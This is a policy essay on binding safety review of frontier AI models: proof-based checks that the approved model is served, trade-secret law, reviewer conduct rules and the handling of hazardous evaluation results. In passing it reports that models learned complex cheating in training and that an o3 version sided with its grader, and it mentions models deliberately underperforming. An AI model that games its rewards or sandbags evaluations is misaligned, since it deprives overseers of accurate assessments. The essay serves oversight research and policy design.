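A false claim normally fails the check, so failures are easier to see here than in an enclave. The worry is a mistake in the method or the checking program that lets false proofs through. Anthropic's team reduced this risk by proving the main properties of the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean to compare with the fast one. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no similar formal checks, and an error there could expose information about the weights even if every proof passed.

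FlashProve does not provide mutual privacy, because the developer runs the model and produces the proof, and so sees every question. Bucknall and colleagues found the same gap in earlier proposals to audit models with zero-knowledge proofs. A reviewer with secret questions would still want an enclave, but could use proofs separately to confirm which model customers receive.

Binding review needs that confirmation more than advisory review does, because the approval covers one model and the developer profits if it can serve another. The regulator could write the developer's commitment into the approval. An inspector with an ordinary customer account could then collect answers and demand proofs for a random selection. If a fraction f of the answers came from an unapproved model, the chance of catching at least one with m proofs would be

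1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

For f = 5% and m = 100, this is 99.4%. With FlashProve's default setting, 100 proofs would take about 16 minutes on one H100, though each would check only one word. Until such proofs cover the arithmetic that developers use, the inspector would have to tolerate some failures from honest companies, and a dishonest company's failures could pass for honest ones. The inspector must also choose which answers to check after the developer has sent them, because a developer that knew in advance could use the approved model for those answers and a different one for the rest.

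## Protecting trade secrets when disclosure is compulsory

Locked rooms and limits on outgoing data can stop a reviewer from taking the weights, but the reviewer can still remember how the developer trained the model. Protecting trade secrets therefore depends mostly on law and on rules for reviewers. Both matter more under binding review, because the developer can no longer protect a secret by withholding it.

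### Secrets that are also evidence

A safety review may involve four kinds of trade secrets, and each helps a rival for much the same reason it helps a reviewer.

| Trade secret | What a rival could do with it | What a reviewer could learn from it | Narrower evidence that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Copy a technique without paying for the failed experiments | Whether training rewarded cheating or hid warning signs | A sample of training tasks with the reward for each |
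| Compute | Work out how the developer divides its budget | Whether the developer has left out a training run | A check that the chip-hours in the logs match the declared runs |
| Training data | Buy or build the same datasets | Whether the model studied dangerous material or the test questions | Searches that the reviewer writes and the developer's machines run |
| Unreleased plans | Time its own launch | Which models staff already use, and when a decision is due | Notice of each model above an agreed level of capability |

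The overlap between what reviewers need and what rivals want is greatest for training methods. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, summarised in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and later training reinforced it. A reviewer judging whether the next model will behave the same way needs to see what the tasks were and what earned a reward, and a rival would want the same information.

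Apollo Research would go further and have outsiders examine every correction a developer makes during training, such as an added dataset or a replaced task. It argues that each correction may be sensible on its own while the whole series teaches the model to hide its reasoning. The history of corrections would also show outsiders what the developer tried and what worked.

Reviewers can get some evidence about training without learning the developer's methods. Apollo compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. Apollo needed the saved versions for this test, but not a description of how OpenAI produced them. The comparison shows that the model's behavior changed during training, but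 finding out why would probably require knowing the methods.

Developers and evaluators already argue about how to separate intellectual property from evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings said the overlap between the two can lead to disputes and redactions, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

If someone does leave with a secret in memory, the developer may never be able to prove it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly brought with them. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

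Limiting who learns a trade secret is safer than relying on a lawsuit after it leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If only two of ten reviewers see a training method, the risk of it leaking through a reviewer falls by roughly four-fifths. The other eight must trust their colleagues' account of the method.

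### What changes when the developer cannot refuse

A contract protects a developer's secrets in advisory review, but under binding review the developer has only the protections that statutes and the courts provide.

If the reviewer is an American agency, it must also generally give reasons for its decisions, and courts judge those decisions on the evidence the agency had at the time. An advisory evaluator can publish a conclusion without the evidence, but an agency that blocked a product worth billions of dollars on undisclosed grounds would probably lose in court.

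The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how this might work. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The main steps are:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and states its preliminary basis.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate.
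3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with the factual basis and main reasons in writing, and may renew it.
4. The Secretary publishes the final order with redactions. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days, along with any technical assessment.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

More people see the evidence at each step. Showing this evidence to the developer does little harm to the developer's own secrets, but "all information" could include the reviewer's private test questions or results from a competitor's model that the Secretary used for comparison. The hearing clause makes no exception for either. A designer could add an exception that lets the developer's outside lawyers and experts examine such material without passing it to the company.

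A judge can also protect secrets by sealing filings, closing part of a hearing, reading a document privately, or restricting it to outside lawyers. However, American courts presume that the public may see what they do, so a judge needs a reason for each restriction, and the safety of a sealed file still depends on the people who handle it. In 2023, when the US government sued to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, Sony had to supply documents even though it was not a party to the case. Someone blacked out the sensitive parts of one document with a marker pen, but the numbers were still legible in the scanned copy. Reporters could read that one of Sony's games had cost about $220 million to make.

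A developer can weigh the risk of exposing its secrets before it appeals, but it has no such choice if a rival or a campaign group sues to overturn an approval, because the court will want to see the file behind the approval. A statute can reduce the exposure by making sealed filing the default for weights, training methods and hazardous details. The FRONTIER Act sends every challenge to one court, which may help that court gain experience with secret evidence, but the Act has no sealing rule of its own.

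### Legal protections and where they stop

A developer does not lose a trade secret by showing it to a regulator in confidence. US law protects information as a trade secret if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Sharing it with ten reviewers who must keep it confidential is compatible with both conditions, just as sharing it with ten employees is. Publication usually ends the secret for good, whoever was at fault, though damages may compensate the owner.

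The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids US officials to disclose business secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises it. An official who breaks it can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed. The Act covers federal officers and employees and only a few others, so it generally would not apply to a private auditor or METR's staff. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, though they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully.

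A second danger is that someone requests the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. The act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made that exemption much easier to use. Lower courts had long required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped this requirement. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

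Training methods should pass that test easily. The Court left open whether information qualifies without the assurance, so a regulator should give that assurance in writing before it receives any information. The exemption permits an agency to withhold records but does not require it to, and it does not let the agency withhold anything from Congress.

In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These are sensible limits on the kind of archive that made the European Medicines Agency an attractive target. But Article 78 sets no penalty for an expert who breaches confidentiality. It also preserves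 exceptions from the EU's trade-secret directive, one of which covers revealing misconduct to protect the public interest.

Article 78 may soon have to protect a great deal of information. A European Commission draft from March 2026 would make explicit that the Commission's evaluators can get access to weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a provider gives its own staff, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

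### The confidentiality clauses in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits from 2028, gained some of its protections late. The Republican leader in the state senate had complained that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments then clarified who may conduct audits and how auditors must protect proprietary information. The table compares the final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the part of the FRONTIER Act that would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed reviewer.

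| | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Limits the developer may set | Rules against taking notes and against copying, keeping or removing material; review on its premises; confidentiality terms | Reasonable measures, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
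| Who gets the full report | The developer; state officials get a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department; the Attorney General on request |
| Who must keep it | The developer | The developer and the reviewer, with the supporting materials |
| Challenge to a redaction | No procedure in the audit clause | The Commerce Department rules within 30 days and may read the original privately |
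| Public-records requests | Full reports and auditors' notes are exempt if the state obtains them | Reports and supporting materials given to the department are exempt |
| Penalty for a reviewer who leaks | None in the audit clause | None, though the reviewer could lose its licence |

SB 315 leaves more control with the developer than the FRONTIER Act would. Its audit clause does not require a developer's restrictions on the auditor to be reasonable, so a developer could forbid all note-taking during an audit that lasts for months, even though the auditor would still have to sign a detailed report. The FRONTIER Act would give a reviewer grounds to resist such a rule and would require the report to disclose any material limit on access. Whoever makes a binding decision needs to know what the reviewer could not see.

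The FRONTIER Act creates a different danger by requiring the reviewer to keep the supporting materials for at least five years. A reviewer with several clients would accumulate an archive of several developers' secrets. That archive would be the kind of second site that added so much risk in the worked example. It guards against a developer altering the evidence after a dispute begins, but the reviewer could instead keep only a hash of each file and leave the file with the developer. In a dispute, the hash would show whether the developer had produced the original.

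The bill's exemption from public-records requests also has gaps. Since 2009, new secrecy statutes have had to cite a specific paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the FRONTIER Act cites only the section. A court might excuse the omission, and FOIA's fourth exemption would probably protect most of the material anyway, but adding the citation would be easy. The bill also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. Its exemption names only FOIA, so the protection of any copies they hold would depend on each state's law.

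The technology trade group NetChoice said the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The revised text partly addresses this concern by allowing security protocols, but it gives a developer no specific remedy against a reviewer's employee who discloses its secrets. Its immunity for licensed reviewers covers losses from a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, so a developer could apparently still sue over an ordinary leak.

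### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use some of the data when considering rivals' applications and disclose some to the public.

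The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972**, the law gave no guarantee of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, and disclosure was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law expressly protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing or using that data in breach of the promise could be a taking.
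- **From October 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose the data. A company that submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell, had no claim.

Where a taking had occurred, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure. Compensation would do little for a developer whose main method has reached its rivals, and it could cost the government a great deal.

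An AI review program should state its rules for using and disclosing trade secrets before it collects them. Private disclosure to a reviewer probably isn't a taking, because the developer can still keep the secret from competitors. Publishing the secret is more likely to be a taking, and so is using one developer's methods to set requirements for another after promising the first developer not to.

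Courts have since limited the Monsanto bargain. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property, and distinguished Monsanto as a case about hazardous substances. A legislature relying on the Monsanto bargain would therefore do well to record why it considers frontier models hazardous.

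#### xAI's challenge to California

A pending case tests how these arguments apply to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, covering 12 topics, including the datasets' sources, size and collection dates. xAI sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

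On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law, while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted xAI's right to sue but found its takings claim too abstract. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without giving away secrets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* considers the law's retroactive reach a more promising argument for xAI. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. Developers of the earlier systems therefore had no notice of the duty when they built them, and notice also decided the Monsanto case.

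xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In its reply brief, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

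The appeal's outcome will matter less for binding review than its subject suggests. The appeal concerns only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and AB 2013 requires public disclosure, whereas a reviewer can keep what it sees confidential. A win for xAI might even make confidential review more attractive to legislatures. If California wins, the ruling will support short public summaries but have little bearing on training methods. Either way, the case shows that a developer has to name the secret at stake and explain how disclosure would destroy it. A review statute could likewise require a developer that wants to restrict access to a document to state which passage is secret, who could exploit it and what narrower evidence it offers instead.

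### Rules for the people who know

Lawsuits come after a leak, while rules about what reviewers promise, where they work and what they invest in are meant to prevent one. Two earlier scandals give some idea of how well such rules work.

#### Inspectors who wanted to work for the inspected

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American companies. It keeps secret which audits it will examine, because a firm that knew could tidy up the files beforehand. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired an inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection material with him. A second inspector, Cynthia Holder, passed on information before joining KPMG the same year. A third, Jeffrey Wada, stayed at the regulator and leaked lists of upcoming inspections while looking for a job at KPMG.

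KPMG staff used the lists to review the selected audits again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in training exams, and a jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of wire fraud. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation are not property under the fraud laws, which undercut the theory behind the verdicts. A legislature that wants to punish such leaks should therefore create a specific offence rather than rely on general fraud law.

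In this case, the regulator's secrets leaked to KPMG, the firm it was inspecting, and none of KPMG's own secrets got out. The inspectors wanted better jobs, which KPMG could offer. The equivalent leak from an AI reviewer would be a list of test questions, or of the training runs an inspector plans to examine, which would help a developer pass a review it should fail.

#### Nondisclosure duties

A nondisclosure agreement is the simplest rule, but it is weak by itself. No reviewer could pay damages close to the value of a secret worth billions of dollars, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly grows with the secret's value. The developer can also sue the reviewer's employer, but a small nonprofit may not be able to pay either. Stealing a trade secret is already a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, as in the case of Linwei Ding at Google, but prosecutors must prove intent, so the law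 would not cover a careless remark at a conference.

Federal tax law offers a better model. Officials and contractors who disclose tax returns without authorisation can be imprisoned for up to five years. In January 2024 a judge gave Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, the full five years for leaking the returns of Donald Trump and other wealthy people. The case shows that such a law can be enforced against outside contractors, but may not deter someone who believes a leak is justified.

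Reviewers bound to confidentiality must still be able to report danger. US law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A review statute should extend this protection to reports of serious safety risks even when no law has been broken. Otherwise, the penalties for disclosure will deter reviewers who know of such risks from reporting them. Heavy penalties also discourage applicants for review jobs, especially if they cover honest mistakes. Reserving prison for deliberate disclosure and treating carelessness as grounds for dismissal would avoid most of this problem.

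#### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a former reviewer from joining a developer until the secrets have lost some of their value. If the value of a method halves every h months, the share left after w months is

2^(−w/h).

If a trade secret lost half its value every six months, for example, 25% would remain after a year and about 6% after two, so a fairly short delay in disclosure would prevent most of the loss. Delay helps much less with secrets that stay sensitive, such as an unfixed weakness in a developer's security.

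Uuk proposes barring EU evaluators from working for any provider for 12 months after they serve. The bar is meant to keep evaluators independent, since an expert who hopes for a job may write a kinder assessment. It also protects secrets, and would have addressed all three leakers in the KPMG case, who were rewarded with a job or the hope of one.

A one-year waiting period makes reviewers harder to recruit, because people who understand frontier models would have to give up a year of very high salaries at the companies that build them. A regulator could pay reviewers during the wait. For someone who serves two years and then waits one, this raises the pay bill per year of work by half. That is probably affordable compared with a developer's revenue, though a legislature may disagree. If the rule applies only to jobs at rivals of the company under review, reviewers can still work for universities,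 government or other evaluators during the wait.

Rules on entry are harder to set, because the developers employ many of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. Uuk would let people come straight from industry until August 2028, because qualified evaluators are scarce, and would then exclude anyone who had a conflicting tie to any provider in the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within three years, but it can draw on a much larger profession. Exit matters more than entry for secrecy, because a departing reviewer can take the reviewed developer's secrets along, while a reviewer arriving from a rival brings that rival's secrets.

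A contract may not be enough to impose the waiting period, because California, where several leading developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job. The rule would have to come from a statute, and a federal statute would avoid doubts about which state's law applies.

#### One company at a time

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

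Limiting each reviewer to one developer reduces the chance that a reviewer lets something slip in conversation or unconsciously reuses one developer's idea in advice to another. It also removes one of the main advantages of outside review. Apollo argues that an external evaluator can pool expertise across several companies, which no internal team can do. A reviewer who has watched one developer's model learn to cheat will recognise the early signs in another's. If nobody reviews more than one company, a regulator may also hold developers to different standards without noticing.

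A rule against reviewing more than one developer would be easier to follow if it applied to individual evaluators rather than whole organisations. METR could then send six employees to Anthropic and a different six to OpenAI, keep their files separate, and ban the two teams from discussing details with each other. If the rule covered whole organisations, every developer would need a different competent evaluator, and there may not be enough of them.

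Companies planning a merger face a similar problem because they must compare sensitive information while still competing. They often use a "clean team", a small group that sees both sides' data and passes on only agreed conclusions. A regulator could similarly let two or three senior reviewers see findings from every developer, but no code or training recipes. They would have to wait longer than other reviewers before joining a developer. These reviewers would know a great deal, but sensitive information would reach far fewer people than if every reviewer moved freely between companies.

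#### Company staff who watch

Reuters reports that another measure under discussion is to have a company's employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer might notice a reviewer copying a document unrelated to the review, but cannot control what the reviewer remembers.

This rule damages independence more than any of the others. Employees might not speak frankly to a reviewer with a colleague in the room. The company would learn which files interest the reviewer, and could prepare its defence or adjust the model before the test. By contrast, the European draft would let the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could track an evaluation.

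A sealed log could help the company investigate leaks while keeping reviewers' work private. The company's machines would record what reviewers open and copy, and encrypt the record with a key held by a court or another neutral party. The company could ask for the relevant part if it had evidence of a leak, but until then it would not know what the reviewers had looked at. Its staff could still check material leaving the building, which would protect secrets without revealing every question a reviewer asks.

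#### Share trading

A binding decision is a valuable secret until the reviewer announces it. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so anyone who knows in advance that a regulator will delay its next model could bet against the shares. An advisory finding may also move the price, but an order that stops sales is likely to move it more.

Reviewers in a binding system can misuse the confidential information they receive, as Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, did. The agency decides whether companies may sell their drugs, and an internal database let Liang see how applications were progressing. Between 2006 and 2011, he bought shares before approvals became public and bet against companies that were about to get bad news. His trades covered 19 companies and brought him more than $3.7 million in gains and avoided losses. Liang pleaded guilty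 in 2011 and received a five-year prison sentence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already restricted its employees' holdings in the companies it regulated when Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, traded on confidential information about drug applications. Liang evaded the restriction by using accounts in the names of relatives and acquaintances. A ban that relies on reviewers to report their own accounts will miss such trades. Investigators can compare unusual trades with the list of people who knew about a decision, which is easier if the list is short. Liang would probably have had less inside information to trade on if the FDA's database had shown each chemist only the applications they were working on.

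Barring AI reviewers only from owning Anthropic shares would be too narrow. A delay at one developer may help its rivals or hurt the companies that supply its chips and computing power, and people can bet on AI releases in prediction markets. A workable rule would cover developers, their main suppliers and investors, and any bet on a model's release. It should also apply to reviewers' spouses and dependants, but allow broad index funds, since it is hard to save for retirement without owning some technology shares.

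Requiring reviewers to sell their shares in developers deters few candidates overall, but it deters many former employees of a developer, who may hold most of their wealth in its shares. Selling at once could leave them with a large tax bill. US government officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can defer the tax if they reinvest in approved funds, and Congress could extend this deferral to private reviewers. Some candidates will also hold shares that they can't sell yet, and they should not work on any review that could affect the price of those shares.

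The regulator can also shorten the time in which people could profit from inside knowledge. It could hold the final vote after the stock market closes, publish the result before it reopens, and release the reasons once someone has checked them for secrets.

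## Hazardous evaluation details and security clearances

A court can order someone who misused a trade secret to pay its owner, but no payment can make up for a weapon built with a leaked laboratory method. Governments already use security clearances to decide who may see information that dangerous, and using cleared reviewers would help address this part of the secrecy objection. But a clearance takes months to get, and it doesn't automatically cover the material that a developer's own tests produce.

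### How a safety report can help an attacker

To show that a model can help with a weapon, testers have to get the model to give that help and then have an expert check it. They end up with instructions, the prompts that produced them, and confirmation that the instructions are right. The confirmation may be the hardest part for an attacker to get elsewhere, because a novice can't tell a method that works from one that only sounds right.

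An evaluation report can help attackers even if it contains no instructions. If it shows that one model is far better than its rivals at attacking industrial control systems, attackers learn which model to use. Separate scores for each step of a weapons project show which steps the model can handle and which still need a specialist. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute therefore tells evaluators to consider what readers could infer from a release.

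Evaluation material falls into five kinds, and few people need the most dangerous ones to reach a decision.

| Material | What a thief could gain | Who needs it for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions, such as "gives a novice substantial help" | A hint about which model to try | Everyone who votes, the developer and usually the public |
| Scores | Little from an overall score; a guide to the model's strengths from a step-by-step breakdown | Voters need the overall score and its margin of error; subject experts need the breakdown |
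| Test items and answer keys | A list of the hard steps, with solutions | The people who write the test, and an independent expert who checks it |
| Transcripts | Instructions that a specialist has marked right or wrong | The graders, and a second expert who regrades a sample |
| Methods for drawing out a capability | A way past the model's safeguards | The testers, and the developer's staff who repair the safeguards |

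Voters need to know how hard the testers tried. They can learn, without reading any prompts, that the testers spent 400 hours, fine-tuned the model and switched off its filters.

The four main fields of dangerous capability differ in how much harm a leak can do and for how long. A biological or chemical method keeps working for as long as someone can get the ingredients. A description of a software flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once users install the fix, so a reviewer can often publish a hacking transcript after a few months. Someone who steals a nuclear transcript still needs uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely, so the transcript alone is of limited use.

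The law is strictest for nuclear information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. On a plain reading, that would include a transcript in which a company's model produced a sound weapon design. Testers without security clearances could therefore break the law if they got a model to produce one.

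ISED treats chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets as one group that evaluators cannot safely publish. This is reasonable for general guidance, but a binding reviewer will hold thousands of transcripts and needs finer rules so that it can release those that are no longer dangerous.

### What evaluators withhold

The Canadian institute starts from a presumption of openness and distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand a result. Governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

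The institute suggests a substitute for each thing an evaluator holds back. An evaluator that withholds a dangerous dataset can publish how it built and checked the dataset, along with some made-up examples. If it withholds the prompts that got past a filter, it can give a high-level description of the test. The institute also wants evaluators to hold back a large share of ordinary test questions to keep them out of training data.

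Evaluators can nearly always publish statistical details. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A regulator that blocked every model scoring above 80% could not be confident from this result that the model should be blocked. A test with 400 similar questions would narrow the interval to about 79% to 86%, which still includes 80%, and the testers would have four times as much hazardous material to guard.

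SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks before release, has published its rules for redaction. It withholds anything that appears in BioTIER, a set of requests a model should refuse, or that it judges dangerous after consulting people in universities, civil society and government. It states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot have an unfavourable result removed.

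SecureBio protects its tests from developers too. It never shares some of its tasks outside the organization, and it compares a model's results on these private tasks with those on the shared ones. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen them before. Developers receive overall statistics but no answer keys, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. SecureBio also reserves the right to refuse a job if the protections against misuse of its tests are too weak.

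The Canadian and SecureBio approaches mostly concern different material, which is why they seem to disagree about how much a developer should see. A developer can't repair a filter without knowing what got past it, but it doesn't need the answer key to a virology test to make that repair, and it could misuse the key.

Binding review makes this harder. A developer whose release is blocked because of a virology score will want to argue that the questions were flawed, which it can't do with only overall statistics. The FRONTIER Act would entitle it to all the information behind a suspension. One compromise is to let a few of the developer's biologists read the disputed questions on the reviewer's premises, but ban them from taking notes back to the people who train the model. SecureBio would then have to retire those questions, since it could no longer be sure they were secret.

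### How a clearance works

In the United States nobody can apply for a clearance independently. A government agency or a company with classified contracts has to sponsor the person. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record, much of it covering the past ten years.
2. Investigators check the answers against records. For the highest level they also interview the candidate, colleagues and neighbours.
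3. An official weighs the findings against published guidelines and grants or refuses the clearance.
4. The person signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and the government keeps checking financial and criminal records for as long as the clearance lasts.

The classification level depends on how much harm a leak could do. Information is "Confidential" if its release could damage national security, "Secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "Top Secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The Department of Energy has separate clearances for nuclear weapons information.

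People with a security clearance may read classified material at their level only if they need it for their job, a condition known as need to know. A cleared expert on viruses, for example, isn't entitled to see a file on encryption. Cleared people must also do classified work on approved premises, which are much like the supervised rooms that protect model weights.

In early 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most American background checks, took about eight months on average to complete a Top Secret case and roughly half as long for a Secret case. The agency was reducing its backlog that year, so waits may have shortened since. It can also grant interim access after the first checks.

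Eight months is longer than the gap between some model releases, so a regulator has to clear reviewers before it needs them. If it has 18 posts, reviewers stay for three years, and it starts each clearance only when somebody leaves, about three posts will be empty at any time. It can avoid this by keeping a few candidates in the queue, but it has to find useful work for them in the meantime.

Only US citizens can normally get an American clearance. Foreign nationals can sometimes get limited access, up to Secret, if they have a rare skill the government needs. Britain grants clearances to some foreigners but usually expects several years of residence. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work outside their country of birth, so requiring every reviewer to hold a clearance would exclude a good part of a small profession. A regulator can reduce this loss by requiring clearances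 only for people who handle the information in the last three rows of the table, and letting reviewers without clearances study a model's internals or its behaviour under test.

### What a clearance adds

Cleared reviewers can compare a model's answers with what governments know about real weapons programmes. An uncleared chemist may judge that an answer looks workable, while an official with access to intelligence may know that a terrorist group tried the same method and failed. Without this information, a regulator could block a model for describing a method that has already failed, or approve one that has solved the problem that stopped earlier attempts.

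Officials can share some of this knowledge with people who lack clearances. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share with the company's engineers, who used it to create artificial conversations and train the filter on them. The engineers never needed the secrets the agency had used to write the list. A regulator could write tests the same way, although an uncleared tester would have to trust that the officials had chosen the right warning signs.

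Clearances also come with criminal penalties. Someone who deliberately gives classified defence information to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years for each count. This is a much stronger deterrent than a nondisclosure agreement.

However, the penalties may not cover the material that matters most in a review. Outside the nuclear field, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls, so they generally can't classify a transcript from a developer's own biology test. A reviewer with a Top Secret clearance who leaked it might break a contract but no secrecy law. The regulator could commission the test itself, so that the results belong to the government. Alternatively, the legislature could make it a crime to disclose hazardous evaluation details from a review, which is simpler and would also cover uncleared reviewers.

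#### Cleared people who leaked

Jack Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance while working in computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023, at about 21, he posted classified documents on the chat service Discord, apparently to impress friends there. Superiors had caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but left his access in place. A judge sentenced him in November 2024 to 15 years in prison. Edward Snowden also held a clearance, as a contractor, when he copied a huge number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

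Roughly four million people hold US security clearances, and prosecutors charge at most a few dozen of them a year with leaking or spying. That is less than one in 100,000, well below the 0.01% yearly rate in the worked example. But many cleared people rarely see anything worth leaking, and some leakers are never caught. Teixeira's case suggests background checks protect secrets less than limits on what each person can open. His employer could have prevented most of the harm by enforcing need-to-know rules.

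Background checks for security clearances create records that would be dangerous if stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service with similar files on AI reviewers would know which of them had debts or relatives abroad.

#### Expertise and independence

Clearance investigators look into a person's loyalty, honesty and habits. They don't assess whether the person can design a fair test or notice that a model is deliberately underperforming, so a regulator still has to assess those skills separately.

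A cleared reviewer also depends on the government that granted the clearance. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of colleagues at Krebs's employer. Courts seldom examine the reasons for these decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch has broad discretion over clearances. Reviewers who could lose their careers this way may hesitate to reach a conclusion that the White House dislikes.

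The government may itself be in a dispute with the company under review. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A binding scheme could protect reviewers by fixing their terms of office and letting them appeal the loss of a clearance to an independent panel, though a president would probably resist the panel.

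### American reviews behind closed doors

The voluntary framework that US officials finished in August 2026 shows that secrecy can extend beyond hazardous details. Only companies that take part will see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The executive order of 2 June classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability and the threshold that brings a model under the framework, but not the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

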